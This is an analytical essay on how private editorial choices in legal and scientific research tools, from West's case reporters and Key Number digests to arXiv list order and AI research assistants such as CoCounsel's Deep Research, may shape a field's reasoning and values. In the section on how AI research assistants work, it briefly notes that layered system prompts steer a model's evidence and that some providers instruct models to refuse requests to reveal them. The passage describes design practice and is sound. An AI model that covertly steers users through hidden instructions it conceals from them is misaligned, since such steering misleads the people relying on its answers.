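# Private editorial choices in research tools and their influence on a field's values

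## What an editorial choice is and how it could change a field's values

Lawyers, doctors and scientists mostly reach their field's knowledge through tools that other people built, such as printed series of court decisions, databases and, lately, AI assistants. A knowledge tool is any product through which members of a field find and read its sources. Editorial choices are its makers' decisions about what to include, how to sort and summarise it, what to show first and, if the tool contains a language model, what instructions to give the model. Many of the makers are private companies, and their customers seldom see them make these choices. Legal scholars have long argued that such choices changed how American lawyers think. If they are right, editorial choices could also change a field's values, meaning what its members treat as important, as a good argument and as a proper aim.

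### One question, answered twice

In an exercise from CALI's *Judicial Opinions & Common Law*, a textbook chapter for American law students, an antiques dealer in Kentucky finds an 1861 musket at a garage sale and sells it online to a buyer who turns out to be a federal agent. As far as she remembers, it is the only gun she has ever sold. Prosecutors charge her with dealing in firearms without a licence, and her lawyer needs to know whether any federal court has held that an isolated sale does not put a person in the business of dealing in firearms.

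In print, the lawyer starts with the Federal Practice Digest, a many-volume index from the law publisher West. It groups headnotes from many cases by subject. A headnote is an editor's short statement of a point of law, printed above the court's opinion. She looks up a likely word in the digest's word index, finds a topic and number, turns to that number in the main volumes and reads headnotes until she finds a few promising cases. Then she pulls those cases from the case reporters, the series that print the decisions.

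Other people have affected her answer at every step. Judges marked some opinions as not for publication. West's editors left out trial-court opinions they did not think significant enough to print. For each case they printed, an editor decided which points of law it raised, worded them and gave each a topic and number. If that editor took the one-sale case to be about criminal intent, the lawyer may not find it under licensing. Other people also chose the index words and decided where one series of the digest stops and the next begins. Since a new series does not repeat the old one, a lawyer who opens only the newest can miss older rulings.

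She could instead type the question in plain English into Deep Research, a feature of the legal assistant CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters, which now owns West, launched the feature in August 2025 (Thomson Reuters, 2025). According to the company's *What is Deep Research?*, the software picks out the legal concepts in the question, makes a plan, selects sources and tools, searches several times and writes a report with linked citations and a log of its steps.

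More people shape this answer, and the lawyer can see fewer of them. Constellation Research's *Thomson Reuters brings agentic AI to legal workflows* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supply the underlying models. Each of them chose what its models learned from. Engineers at Thomson Reuters decided which tools the models may use and how to instruct them. Staff grade the output against 150 to 200 standard questions, so somebody also decided what counts as a good answer. The older editorial decisions remain part of the system too. Thomson Reuters' *What true deep research looks like* describes attorney-editors who write a headnote for each point of law and file it under West's Key Number System, its classification of American case law, and says the assistant reasons from that work. A case that an editor filed in an odd place decades ago may therefore be harder for the assistant to find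 too, though it can also search the full text. Thomson Reuters sells the headnotes and has a reason to stress them, so it is unclear how much they influence a report.

### Why it matters which case she finds

In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a court's ruling on a disputed point of law becomes part of the law. Later courts must follow it even if they think it wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. A federal trial judge, for example, must follow the appeals court for her circuit, but that court need not follow her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* adds that only the ruling itself (the *ratio decidendi*) is binding, not the judge's other remarks, and that a later court can "distinguish" the earlier case by pointing to a difference in the facts and making a narrower ruling. If someone finds it,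 a favourable ruling from the appeals court above Kentucky could therefore decide the matter for the antiques dealer, while one from another circuit could only persuade the court.

Judges rarely state their ruling in a single sentence, which leaves room for someone else to do it. The encyclopedia's example is a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, but the ruling might cover only beverages, anything people consume, or any article that can injure when its maker is careless. Readers who rely on a one-sentence headnote get the level of generality its editor picked, instead of weighing the court's reasoning in the full judgment and picking one themselves.

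### The five kinds of choice

*Selection* is deciding what a tool contains. For instance, an editor of West's Education Law Reporter has to decide whether a contract dispute that happens to involve a university belongs in it.

*Classification* puts each item under a heading. In West's system, a heading combines a topic with a numbered subtopic. A University of Idaho library guide gives the example "Adverse Possession" 7(3), whose topic is the rule by which a long-term occupier can gain title to land. *Summary* replaces a long text with a short one, as the headnote does for the snail case.

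*Ranking* is the order in which a tool shows results or passes them to a language model. arXiv, the site where physicists post their papers, announces new ones each weekday, roughly in the order they were submitted. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) point out that its astrophysics lists averaged about thirty entries, and a standard browser window had room for only the first two.

Only tools with a language model involve *instruction*, the directions a maker gives the model. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that tells its model to provide healthy recipes. A user who asks what to cook gets healthy recipes and has no way of knowing that she would otherwise have got a different list.

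### How an AI research assistant works

An AI research assistant is a language model that searches for sources, selects among them and writes an answer that cites them. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces such a system to three actions: search, fetch and stop. Each search returns the top $k$ results, and for each one the model sees only a title, an address and a snippet. A fetch brings back the page itself. The pages accumulate in an evidence pool $\mathcal{D}$, and from the user's question $q$ and that pool the model $f$, with trained parameters $\theta$, writes the report:

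$$r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D})$$

The formula leaves out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives the model before the user's question. If we write the system prompt as $s$, the report becomes $f_\theta(s, q, \mathcal{D})$. The model also has $s$ in its context when it decides what to search for and what to open, so $s$ can change the evidence $\mathcal{D}$ as well as the wording of the answer.

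An AI research tool cuts its search results sharply before it writes an answer. *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026) describes a test of a legal search system in which a first pass fetches 100 candidates and a second model, a reranker, keeps five. This setting is meant to resemble working systems, which typically use only a short evidence list. The model that writes the answer never receives the other 95. Many of those will be irrelevant, but *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on Canadian case law, notes that some questions have more relevant cases than even a lawyer would read. A ranking can therefore be free of mistakes and still determine which of many good authorities the lawyer sees.

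Reading also involves choices. In the system described in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), a coordinating model gives each reading model a note on what kind of information to look for, and the reading models pass on only snippets. *MuninAI* (2026) presents a research agent for independent groups. The agent's screening step can keep a paper, discard it or keep it based on its abstract alone. Its designers want every citation labelled with how deeply the model read the source, because "synthesised from 100 sources" overstates the work if the model read only the abstracts of 70. Commercial and open systems differ in many details, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that they increasingly share one loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesise.

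The user sees little of the system prompt, and often nobody sees all of it. As Neumann and colleagues explain, the company that trained the model writes a base layer and the company that deploys it adds another, usually without seeing what others wrote. The user's question comes last and has the lowest priority. Some providers also tell their models to refuse if a user asks to see the system prompt.

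### The chain a claim of influence needs

A claim that a tool changed its field's values depends on four causal links: the editorial choice changes what people see, what they see changes what they cite, what they cite changes how they reason, and how they reason changes, over years, what the field values. Each link needs its own evidence, which is harder to collect for the later links.

Usage logs record what people see, so that is the easiest to check. On arXiv, astrophysics papers at the top of the daily list received a median of 82 per cent more early downloads than papers lower down. An AI assistant complicates this because it may retrieve a case without mentioning it to a lawyer. A study of such a tool would need records of both what it retrieved and what it displayed.

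To test whether an editorial choice affects citation, one can compare items that the tool treated differently and count later references. Haque and Ginsparg did this for papers from 2002 to 2004 and found that those in first position on the daily list had a median citation count 83 per cent higher. That figure alone is weak evidence of the list's effect, because authors knew when the daily deadline fell and many raced to submit just after it to get the top spot; perhaps those with strong papers raced hardest. Haque and Ginsparg therefore set aside everything that arrived in the first half-hour and looked at papers that had reached the top by luck. The advantage in first place fell to 44 per cent. That group has only 147 papers, but pooling the first three positions gives a firmer result, a median of 12 citations against 9 for papers in positions 10 to 40. The citations came in over the following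 years, although each list lasted only one day.

A research tool can change what people cite without changing how they reason. The musket lawyer might cite whichever case the digest offered and still make the argument she had already planned. To show that reasoning changed, a researcher has to read the opinions, briefs or papers and find different arguments, distinctions or categories in the work of people who used the tool. This is slow, and researchers often count words instead, which is a poor substitute.

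A field's values have to be measured separately, and computer science has produced two ways to do it. Abeba Birhane's thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports a study of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers in which annotators read more than 3,500 sentences and marked the values each one promoted. When two people annotated the same paper, they agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They used word lists to detect ten values, including performance, novelty, simplicity and openness. In the AI subfields, seven of the ten became more common over the decade.

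So a field's professed values can change within ten years, and researchers can observe the change. But abstracts record what authors think will please readers and reviewers, which is close to a field's values but not the same, and neither study tried to trace a shift to a tool. To show that a tool caused such a shift, someone would have to take similar measurements before and after the tool changed, both in a field that relied on it and in a similar field that did not.

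### Reflecting a field and shaping it

A research tool's influence on its field is hard to prove because a good tool would resemble the field anyway. If lawyers reason in the categories of their digest, they may have learned those categories from it, or its editors may have copied categories that lawyers already used.

The best-known argument that editorial choices influence a field also shows how hard it is to separate that influence from what the field already believed. Berring (2000), in *Legal Research and the World of Thinkable Thoughts*, argued that people stop noticing a classification as they grow used to it. They learn the law through its headings until the headings seem to be the law, and the system ends up defining which thoughts are "thinkable". Yet Berring also traces West's main divisions to the Harvard curriculum of the 1870s, and from there to William Blackstone's eighteenth-century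 lectures on English law. In his account, West inherited much of its scheme from the profession, and the publisher, the law schools and the treatises then reinforced one another. That may well be right, but it makes it very hard to tell how much West's editors added. The machine-learning study has a smaller version of the same problem. Birhane and her co-workers chose highly cited papers because such papers "reflect and shape" the field's values, and their method cannot separate the two.

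Random assignment can test whether a reference source influences a field. In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) first found that wording in journal articles tended to follow wording in Wikipedia. But one breakthrough paper could prompt both a Wikipedia article and many follow-up papers, so they also ran an experiment. They commissioned experts to write articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia lacked, then posted a random half and withheld the rest. Wording from the posted articles later appeared more in the scientific literature than wording from the withheld ones. Only the posting differed systematically between the two halves, so Wikipedia did shape the literature to some degree. The size of the effect is less certain, since the 2017 version put it at about one word in 300 in related articles and a later version at about one in 830. Shared wording also doesn't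 establish that researchers adopted the articles' reasoning.

Thompson and Hanley had good reason to count words instead of citations, because scientists almost never cite Wikipedia (about one article in 10,000 does) and universities tell them not to. Lawyers likewise use headnotes to understand a case and then cite only the case, as CALI teaches its students. A tool's own words can therefore enter a field's reasoning without the tool being cited, so few citations are not evidence that it had no influence.

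Randomised trials cannot test older cases, such as West's possible influence on American law. Researchers can instead look for accidental differences, such as a list order that nobody planned, a date when a publisher changed its system, or a jurisdiction that used a different system. These comparisons provide weaker evidence than an experiment, but much stronger evidence than a resemblance between a tool's editorial choices and a field's values.

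### Steering and side effects

An editorial choice can influence a field without anyone intending it to. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the outlook of a system's creators, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour that results. One of their examples is C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. Its makers filtered it to remove harmful content, but the filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. Murray-Rust and colleagues also object to the word "bias" when nobody states the standard a system deviates from. This objection applies to research tools too, because a digest or ranking has to put something first. A critic who calls the order biased should say what order would have been fair.

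Steering is deliberate when a maker chooses an option in order to move users in a particular direction. The evidence for it lies in contracts, internal messages and the text of instructions, and the motive can be ordinary. One example is an instruction file for connecting AI assistants to Westlaw, West's database, which the site skills.sh reproduces as *cocounsel-legal:deep-research*. It directs the assistant to use Westlaw for any question that case law, statutes or regulations can answer. This openly steers users towards one company's product, but it may also be good advice for many legal questions.

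Such documents will not reveal a side effect that the maker doesn't know about. arXiv's managers sorted papers by arrival time, which seems neutral. In 2008, J. P. Dietrich, an astronomer from outside arXiv, reported that a paper's position in the list correlated with its citation count years later. Ginsparg, the site's founder, and Haque set out to check the finding and called it extraordinarily surprising.

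## West's case reporters: which decisions lawyers could read

For most of the nineteenth century, American lawyers could read a court's decision only if a reporter had printed it. "Reporter" then meant both the person who compiled the volumes and the volumes themselves. Danner, in *More than Decisions*, writes that most reporters had no competitor, often had wide discretion over what to include, and usually published well after the judges had ruled. Some could not make a profit. Duffey (1998) notes in *Genre and Authority* that reporting in Kentucky stopped for lack of sales until the state intervened. Between 1804 and 1814, Kentucky and four other states gave their reporters official status and financial support.

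State involvement also caused problems. *Of Publication and Precedent* (Brenner, 1990) mentions a Pennsylvania law that limited the reporter to two volumes a year, at no more than four dollars each, which gave him no reason to publish a third quickly. One journal complained that the US Supreme Court's reporter had padded his first volume with material that included his own business card. Official state reports often came out a year or more after the decision, a problem for lawyers because the newest ruling could be the binding one.

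Before any national publisher existed, several states had also stopped selecting which decisions to publish. In 1862 a reviewer in the *American Law Register* called Illinois's requirement to publish every case a "disease". A year later the same journal carried a complaint that such laws gave every decision equal importance.

### One publisher for the whole country

John B. West, a salesman in St Paul, Minnesota, started publishing *The Syllabi*, a weekly pamphlet of decisions from the state's supreme court, in 1876. Three years later his company launched the *North Western Reporter*, which covered Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota, Nebraska, Wisconsin and the Dakota Territory. The company added a series for the lower federal courts in 1880, and by 1887 its seven regional series covered every state. The regional and federal series together became the National Reporter System.

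West solved the problem of delay by grouping neighbouring states. Most states decided too few cases in a year to fill more than one volume, so frequent publication made no sense for any of them alone. West pooled their decisions and mailed them in paper parts, called advance sheets, which subscribers could later bind. The company kept its prices low, used one layout for every state and checked the text with the judges. By 1888 every competing regional reporter had closed.

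West also printed thousands of decisions that the official reporters had left out, and these too counted as precedents. States began to drop their own reports, and a research manual that Brenner quotes lists sixteen that had done so. The lower federal courts had never had an official series. Some 233 different reporters had printed their decisions at various times, but after 1880 lawyers depended on West for them. West's policy of printing everything applied mainly to appellate courts. Even so, many decisions had no other printed source, so a private company's editorial choice clearly changed what lawyers could read, which is the first link in the causal chain.

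### The case for printing less

Other publishers sold selected cases instead. In 1871 Bancroft-Whitney began *American Reports*, a series of state decisions likely to be useful anywhere, which left out cases on court procedure and cases of purely local interest. In 1888 the Lawyers Co-operative Publishing Company began *Lawyers' Reports Annotated*, whose editors printed a chosen case with a note that collected other decisions on the same point. In 1918 the selective series merged into *American Law Reports*, the only one of its kind that Brenner found still being published in 1990.

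A lawyer who relied on a selective series of case reports risked facing an opponent who cited a case its editors had left out. Lawyers who feared this had good reason to prefer West, and John West advertised the completeness of his system as one of its great merits. Berring (1994), in *Collapse of the Structure of the Legal Research Universe*, calls the decision to print every available case "a marketing choice" and argues that it helped remake legal thinking.

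England's *Law Reports*, which a council of the profession set up in 1865, print only cases that raise a new point or are of lasting interest. English lawyers could also cite an unreported decision if a barrister who had been in court vouched for it, so a case the editors left out could still count as law. In 1939 the legal scholar A. L. Goodhart put the yearly output at 750 reported cases in England and 40,000 in the United States. Much of that difference came from the number of separate American court systems rather than from West's policy. America then had 48 states and a federal system, which works out to about 800 cases per jurisdiction, close to the English figure. The average state was far smaller than England, however, so it did print more for its size.

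### How much of the flood was West's doing

In *The Ages of American Law* (1977), Yale law professor Grant Gilmore blamed West for the flood of case law. *Cases and Case-Lawyers* (Danner, 2016) collects counts of report volumes by contemporaries and later historians, which allow a rough test of his claim.

| Year | Volumes of American reports | Average yearly growth since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
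| 1821 | about 150 | |
| 1848 | about 800 | 6.4% |
| 1871 | about 2,000 | 4.1% |
| 1884 | 3,798 | 5.1% |
| 1910 | 8,208 | 3.0% |

The number of volumes of reported cases grew fastest, in percentage terms, before West's company existed and slowest after it had covered the country. In absolute terms, growth sped up, from about 50 volumes a year in the middle of the century to about 170 a year after 1884. But different people made these counts by different rules, and the later counts include much duplication. At one point, lawyers in twenty states could buy the same decisions in three separate series.

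Counts of decisions support this. Brenner cites an estimate that 50,000 were reported between 1790 and 1840, 450,000 in the next fifty years and 1,250,000 in the fifty after that. The fifty-year total rose ninefold before West had much of a national system and less than threefold afterwards. Lawyers had also complained about the volume of reports from the start. In 1821, with about 150 volumes in print, Justice Joseph Story of the Supreme Court warned that the profession might find itself "buried alive" in the labyrinths of the law.

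There are many other explanations for the growth in published decisions. In 1882 the lawyer J. L. High blamed busier courts, new courts and official reporters who padded their books. Six states had created intermediate appeals courts by then, and six more did so between 1891 and 1895. The population grew, and railways and factories brought accidents, freight disputes and quarrels over land. The historian Lawrence Friedman, whom Danner sets against Gilmore, attributed much of the growth to "lawyers' own hunger for precedent". West's distinctive contribution was the decisions that nobody else would have printed. Brenner quotes a manual that puts their number at "many thousands", which could be a small or a sizeable share of the total.

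### Citing and arguing

A Minnesota lawyer who subscribed to West for Minnesota's decisions now received Iowa's and Wisconsin's too. In 1892 J. R. Lamar, a Georgia lawyer, said that new cases from every state reached half the law offices in the Union within a week. As a result, lawyers very likely cited other states' courts more often.

Lawyers had been thinking across state lines for decades before West's reporters, though. James Kent, a New York judge, published his *Commentaries on American Law* between 1826 and 1830. Hulsebosch's *Empire of Law* describes how, throughout the country, the work spread the idea that law consists of principles that should hold in every state. Law schools encouraged the same view. Harvard began to teach from collections of cases in 1870, and other schools adopted the method from the late 1880s, just as West completed its coverage.

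Danner relies mostly on what lawyers wrote about their habits, which cannot separate these causes. Counts of out-of-state citations might, because West reached different states in different years. If courts in the states it covered in 1879 began citing decisions from neighbouring states sooner than courts it reached in 1885, that would be real evidence for the second link. Rival regional series would complicate the comparison, but it would still be better evidence than lawyers' testimony.

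Even more testimony describes how lawyers argued. Critics used the term "case-lawyer" for someone who hunted for a matching precedent and neglected the principle behind it. An 1898 review told of a lawyer who found a case just like his own, but his opponent successfully objected that it concerned a cow and the present dispute concerned a hog. Around the same time, Judge U. M. Rose lamented that law was turning into "a mere question of patterns".

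The complaint about case-lawyers is much older than West. Jesse Bledsoe told law students in Nashville in 1827 that a mere case-lawyer could never be a great lawyer, and English journals were using the term by 1828. English and Scottish lawyers were still worrying about the problem at the end of the century, though they had no National Reporter System.

West encouraged lawyers to look for cases with facts like their own. In the early 1900s its representatives lectured at law schools, and in 1906 it published a textbook on legal research. Roger Cooley, one of those representatives, told law librarians in 1909 that a lawyer should work out the principle before coming to the library, where he wanted cases that applied it to similar facts. So the company was teaching a way of reasoning that suited its product. It is unclear whether the lessons changed how lawyers reasoned, since courts already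 rewarded those who brought a close precedent. It is plausible that citing cases this way shaped legal reasoning, but there is little evidence specific to West.

### The Restatements and Legal Realism

In 1923 leading judges, lawyers and professors founded the American Law Institute, which went on to publish the Restatements, setting out the common law as organised rules. John W. Davis, then president of the American Bar Association, directly linked the project to the volume of cases when he welcomed the institute as a way out of the "Serbonian bog" of case law. But in 1916 he had looked to judges for the remedy, asking them to write fewer and shorter opinions and to publish them more selectively. The volume of cases added pressure to an existing demand for organised rules. Reformers had been calling for a code since the 1820s, when all the American reports would have fitted in one bookcase.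 The states' courts also disagreed with one another, so someone would have wanted to reconcile them however many cases West printed.

Gilmore thought the National Reporter System might have done more to shape American law than Christopher Langdell, who introduced the case method at Harvard, the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes and all the law professors put together. He argued that the mass of published cases helped to produce Legal Realism, a movement of the 1920s and 1930s whose members held that rules and precedents often do not settle a case. If lawyers can read only a few hundred decisions, those decisions may seem to form a consistent system. If lawyers can read them all, a diligent one can find authority for either side. Precedent then no longer explains why one side won, and scholars start to look for the explanation in the facts, in policy or in the judge.

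Some people described something like this at the time. Edward Whitney wrote in 1904 that judges facing a hopeless "wilderness of authorities" increasingly followed their own sense of fairness without mentioning the precedents. In 1914 an Ohio court complained that anyone who searched long enough could find a parallel for even an absurd argument. Benjamin Cardozo, a leading New York judge, wrote in 1924 that an "avalanche of decisions" was making citation matter less and principle matter more.

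The dates are a problem for Gilmore, however. A post on the legal blog Balkinization, *realism of formalist age* (2007), quotes Henry Craft's 1878 warning of "inconsistent and conflicting decisions", made a year before the *North Western Reporter* appeared. Holmes published *The Common Law*, with its claim that the life of the law has been experience, in 1881, when West's regional coverage was still confined to the upper Midwest. Realism came more than thirty years after West had covered the country, which leaves room for many other influences.

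Contemporaries also drew opposite conclusions from the growing number of published decisions. In 1884 the jurist John Dillon expected it to make lawyers return to principles, but a dozen years later Rose thought it had displaced principles. A theory that fits both outcomes is hard to test. Gilmore's argument better explains why Realism convinced so many lawyers than where its ideas came from.

Practising lawyers, meanwhile, seem to have kept their old values. Berring remarks that seventy years after Cardozo's warning they still strung citations together and still highly prized a case that matched on every point. This is a problem for the fourth link in the chain, because the scholars' theory of precedent changed but what the profession rewarded in daily work apparently changed much less.

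### When courts took over the choosing

In the late nineteenth century, an American Bar Association committee considered whether courts should withhold some opinions from print. It concluded that nobody could suppress public papers, but by the late 1940s some federal courts were withholding opinions. In 1964 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, resolved that judges should release for publication only opinions "of general precedential value".

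Under a 1973 model rule, a court would publish an opinion only if it made or changed a rule of law, involved a legal issue of continuing public interest, criticised existing law or resolved a conflict between authorities. The federal appeals courts adopted their own versions, and by 1990 several barred lawyers from citing unpublished opinions as precedent.

Judges had therefore taken back much of the choice that West had made for them, but they still depended on the company. In practice, an opinion was "published" if it appeared in full in West's *Federal Reporter*. One federal judge, whom Brenner quotes, wrote, "This leaves us in the hands of the West Publishing Company." Whether an opinion counted as precedent now depended on whether judges chose to publish it in a private company's product.

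Under the rules, judges predicted, as they finished an opinion, whether a later lawyer would need it. Defenders of the rules thought the alternative was worse. In a 1986 dissent, Judge Warren Ferguson argued that if unpublished decisions controlled, only clients who could afford a clerk in every courthouse could litigate the great issues. His argument lost force as courts released unpublished opinions to the databases LEXIS and Westlaw. Lawyers with a subscription could then read decisions they were not allowed to cite. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1 now lets them cite unpublished federal opinions issued since the start of 2007, but each court decides how much weight to give them.

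## The Key Number System: how decisions were classified

West's reporters print decisions roughly in the order in which courts issue them, so even a lawyer who owned every volume needed a way to find the few decisions that dealt with her problem. *Electronically Manufactured Law* (Kuh, 2008) quotes a 1953 research manual explaining that law books are arranged by jurisdiction and date, not by subject. West's digests arranged decisions by subject, and in 1908 West introduced the Key Number System as a single scheme for cases from every state. The digests affected which decisions lawyers read side by side and under what heading. This could influence lawyers' reasoning more directly than the reporters had by affecting which decisions they could read.

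### From an opinion to a number

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. A West editor wrote a headnote for each point of law in the opinion, in the order the points came up. According to one headnote, the doctrine of "separate but equal" has no place in public education, "since separate educational facilities are inherently unequal". The Court had written these as two separate sentences, and the editor joined them with "since", which makes the second the reason for the first.

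An editor also had to give the headnote a place in West's outline of the law. KU Law's *The Great Headnote/Key Number Confusion*, a law librarian's guide, gives its present position, which runs, in paraphrase, from the broadest heading to the narrowest:

constitutional law → equal protection → groups of people → race and ethnicity → schooling → public schools → general rulings

The short form is Constitutional Law 3278(1). A digest uses that number to group the matching headnotes from every other case in its jurisdiction. Kansas and Missouri have separate digests, and regional ones cover groups of states, but they all use the same numbers. A Kansas lawyer with one good case can therefore look up its number in the Missouri digest to find out what the courts there have said.

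This outline sorts first by constitutional guarantee, then by the kind of person affected, and then by setting. An outline that began with schools would have put the *Brown* headnote near rulings on curriculum and discipline. West has also changed the number. The guide lists three earlier ones, 220, 220(2) and 220(2.1), which look like successive subdivisions of one crowded heading before West moved the point to a new part of the topic.

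West's editors sorted about 55,000 cases a year into more than 100,000 classes, according to Callister's *Law and Heidegger's Question Concerning Technology* (2007). Gallacher, in *Mapping the Social Life of the Law*, judged that a rival index would be prohibitively expensive to build, and free legal databases have mostly left their users to search by word. Few people outside West have therefore been able to offer lawyers a different arrangement of the same cases.

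### The mangy dog

Dan Dabney, who taught library science before he went to work for West, defended the system in a 2007 article with an example that Custer (2010) recounts in *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts versus the Facts of Empirical Research*. A man buys a dog that turns out to be mangy, and the seller refuses to refund him. He asks his brother-in-law, a lawyer, what he can do. The lawyer thinks about warranties rather than dogs, specifically the implied warranty of merchantability, which is a promise the law reads into a merchant's sale that the goods are fit for ordinary use. So he opens the digest at the topic Sales and turns to the numbers on warranties.

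The heading puts the dog among other defective goods, and Dabney thought this was the great strength of the system. A ruling about a quite different purchase may settle the buyer's case, even if the word "dog" never appears in it. Dabney made the same point about "chattel", the legal term for movable property. Judges write about cows, pianos and cars, and nobody could list every such word for a computer search, but an editor who has read the cases can put them all under one heading.

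Courts have taken the same route as Dabney's lawyer. In *Dempsey v. Rosenthal* (1983), a buyer sought a refund from a kennel for a pet dog named Mr. Dunphy. The judge first considered the written health guarantee, then classed Mr. Dunphy as "goods" under the Uniform Commercial Code, the standard American statute on sales, and turned to the implied warranties. The judge relied on a statute and an earlier Georgia case to apply sales law to the dog. West's editors could file such a decision under Sales just by following the court's reasoning.

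Custer, a law librarian at the University of Kansas, tried the problem himself, starting with the word "dogs". He looked it up in the Descriptive Word Index, the digest's alphabetical guide to facts and terms, which led him to some useful cases under Animals 1.5(4), a heading on dogs as property. He also challenged Dabney's claim that "dog law" had no place in West's scheme and became possible only with word searching. Custer found a 1927 annotation on the constitutionality of "dog laws", a 1902 casebook stating that dogs now had a well-established legal status, and more than eighty law review articles from before 1980 that used the phrase.

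This is good evidence against the idea that lawyers cannot think of a category that their digest lacks. But Custer's search supports a weaker claim, that the digest influences where lawyers begin. A lawyer who arrives at Sales will ask what the seller promised, while one who arrives at Animals will ask what kind of property a dog is. Both may eventually get to the warranty, but they will start with different cases and probably write different first drafts of the argument.

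Custer's computer searches also supported Dabney's argument more than Custer acknowledged. When he searched Westlaw for sales of defective dogs, he got just over thirty results, and adding three synonyms for "defective" raised that to 134. "Chattel sales" appeared in six documents, while "sale of chattel" appeared in almost 3,000. Custer took these figures as proof that word searching is flexible, but they also mean that a lawyer who chose the wrong phrase would have missed nearly everything, as Dabney had complained.

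### A closed universe

Berring made the best-known case that the headings influenced lawyers, and he traced them back through Langdell's Harvard curriculum to Blackstone's lectures. Blackstone had failed to get a chair in Roman law at Oxford, so he taught the common law, which scholars of the time regarded as a hodgepodge of local custom. He organized it so that his listeners, young gentlemen who would have property to manage, could learn it. His published lectures became the basic law book of the United States.

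In Berring's view, West added closure, meaning that its outline purported to have a place for any legal situation that could arise. A treatise writer can leave out whatever doesn't fit, but West's editors had to put every point in every case somewhere. Berring took his account of how users stop noticing a classification from *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's book on medical classification. In that account, someone makes a choice for convenience or to settle a dispute between rival claims, and later users take the result for granted. Berring first heard the phrase "thinkable thoughts" from Dabney, who by 2000 was working in research and development at West.

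Kuh explains in more detail how a heading might influence a lawyer. Someone researching in print uses the headings to decide which theories might apply, then finds each case with a headnote and number already attached. Kuh draws on psychological research about labels, categories and confirmation bias (people's tendency to favour evidence that fits what they already think). A lawyer who reads "warranty" before the facts is more likely to notice facts that bear on a warranty. Kuh predicted that lawyers who moved to online research would choose more varied legal theories for the same facts and pursue more hopeless ones. Her predictions are based on general psychology and a comparison of research methods, so they still need to be tested on people doing legal research, for instance by giving similar researchers the same problem in print and online.

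Berring's account of the first legal databases raises a difficulty for his thesis. LEXIS let lawyers search the full text of cases, so they no longer needed the headings, yet he thought their thinking changed only at a "glacial" pace. Judges still wrote in the old terms, and a good searcher had to guess the judge's words. Perhaps judges had learned the digest's categories so well that they no longer needed the digest. But they would also have kept using the old terms if the categories had been theirs all along and West's editors had copied them.

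Some people still noticed the scheme. In the early twentieth century the New York lawyer James DeWitt Andrews campaigned for a new classification of American law. He drew in, and sometimes antagonised, prominent figures such as Roscoe Pound and William Howard Taft before the founding of the American Law Institute in 1923 ended his plans (Danner, *James DeWitt Andrews*, 2017). In 1935 Charles Ulrich complained in the *Michigan Law Review* that digest-makers chose their headings largely by "historical accident, intuition, or editorial caprice". These men plainly did not mistake the digest's order for the law itself, but they were reformers with a special interest in classification, and a busy practitioner may have given it much less thought.

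### Reform and the missing heading

Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic, two founding figures of critical race theory, the study of how law and racial power affect each other, were concerned more with what lawyers fail to think of than with how they think in general. In *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?* (1989, reissued 2012), they argued that commercial indexes make legal research easier but confine it to channels set in advance, until reform becomes "difficult even to imagine". Wheeler's *An Introduction to "Critical Legal Research"* (2021) lists the three tools they had in mind: the Library of Congress subject headings, the *Index to Legal Periodicals* and West's digests. Delgado and Stefancic called the problem the "triple helix dilemma" because they thought the three systems copied old ideas into new work much as DNA copies itself.

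*Rodrigo's Reappraisal* (Delgado and Stefancic, 2021) restates the argument as a dialogue between a law professor and his younger friend Rodrigo. Rodrigo imagines a lawyer who defends poor tenants against eviction from public housing. The usual searches lead her to the usual defences, which the other side has long been able to answer. She needs a new idea, but the index may not yet include terms such as "gentrification" and "renters' strikes", let alone "housing developments—resistance to". Without a heading, the relevant cases are scattered, and she may never learn that other tenants have tried what she is looking for.

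Harker (2021), in *Invisible Hands and the Triple (Quadruple?) Helix Dilemma*, cites West's subtopic "Parentage and legitimacy in general", under the topic Parent and Child, and suggests that teachers ask students what social values it reflects. A lawyer who thinks of her case as one about a child's right to support has to look under a heading that makes the parents' marriage an issue.

New subjects tend to get headings late. John West wrote in 1909 that his readers no longer needed the title Piracy, and that their forefathers had not needed Street Railways, Electricity or Telegraphs and Telephones. Editors added the newer headings after courts had begun to decide such cases, so the first lawyers to sue an electric company had to search elsewhere. They still won enough rulings to justify a heading. Rodrigo's tenant lawyer has the same difficulty, though Rodrigo says only that her terms "might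 not" be in the index. Showing real harm would require finding a heading that arrived late and an argument that lawyers failed to make in the meantime.

*Brown* is evidence against the strong form of the claim. Civil-rights lawyers spent years attacking "separate but equal" in court when print research was all they had, and they persuaded the Supreme Court to abandon it for public schools. West's headings therefore did not make that reform unimaginable. But we can't infer from one famous victory how many other arguments never occurred to anyone, and such arguments leave no record.

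In 2007 Delgado and Stefancic concluded that computer searching had not solved the problem. A searcher types words she knows from experience or from earlier searches, so she finds cases that use those words. "A computer is good at showing you what is", they wrote, but it cannot show what might be. They proposed that researchers look at the classification from a different angle and ask what it leaves out. If they are right about computers, though, West's headings may have mattered less than they thought in 1989, because lawyers' habits can produce the same narrowness without the headings.

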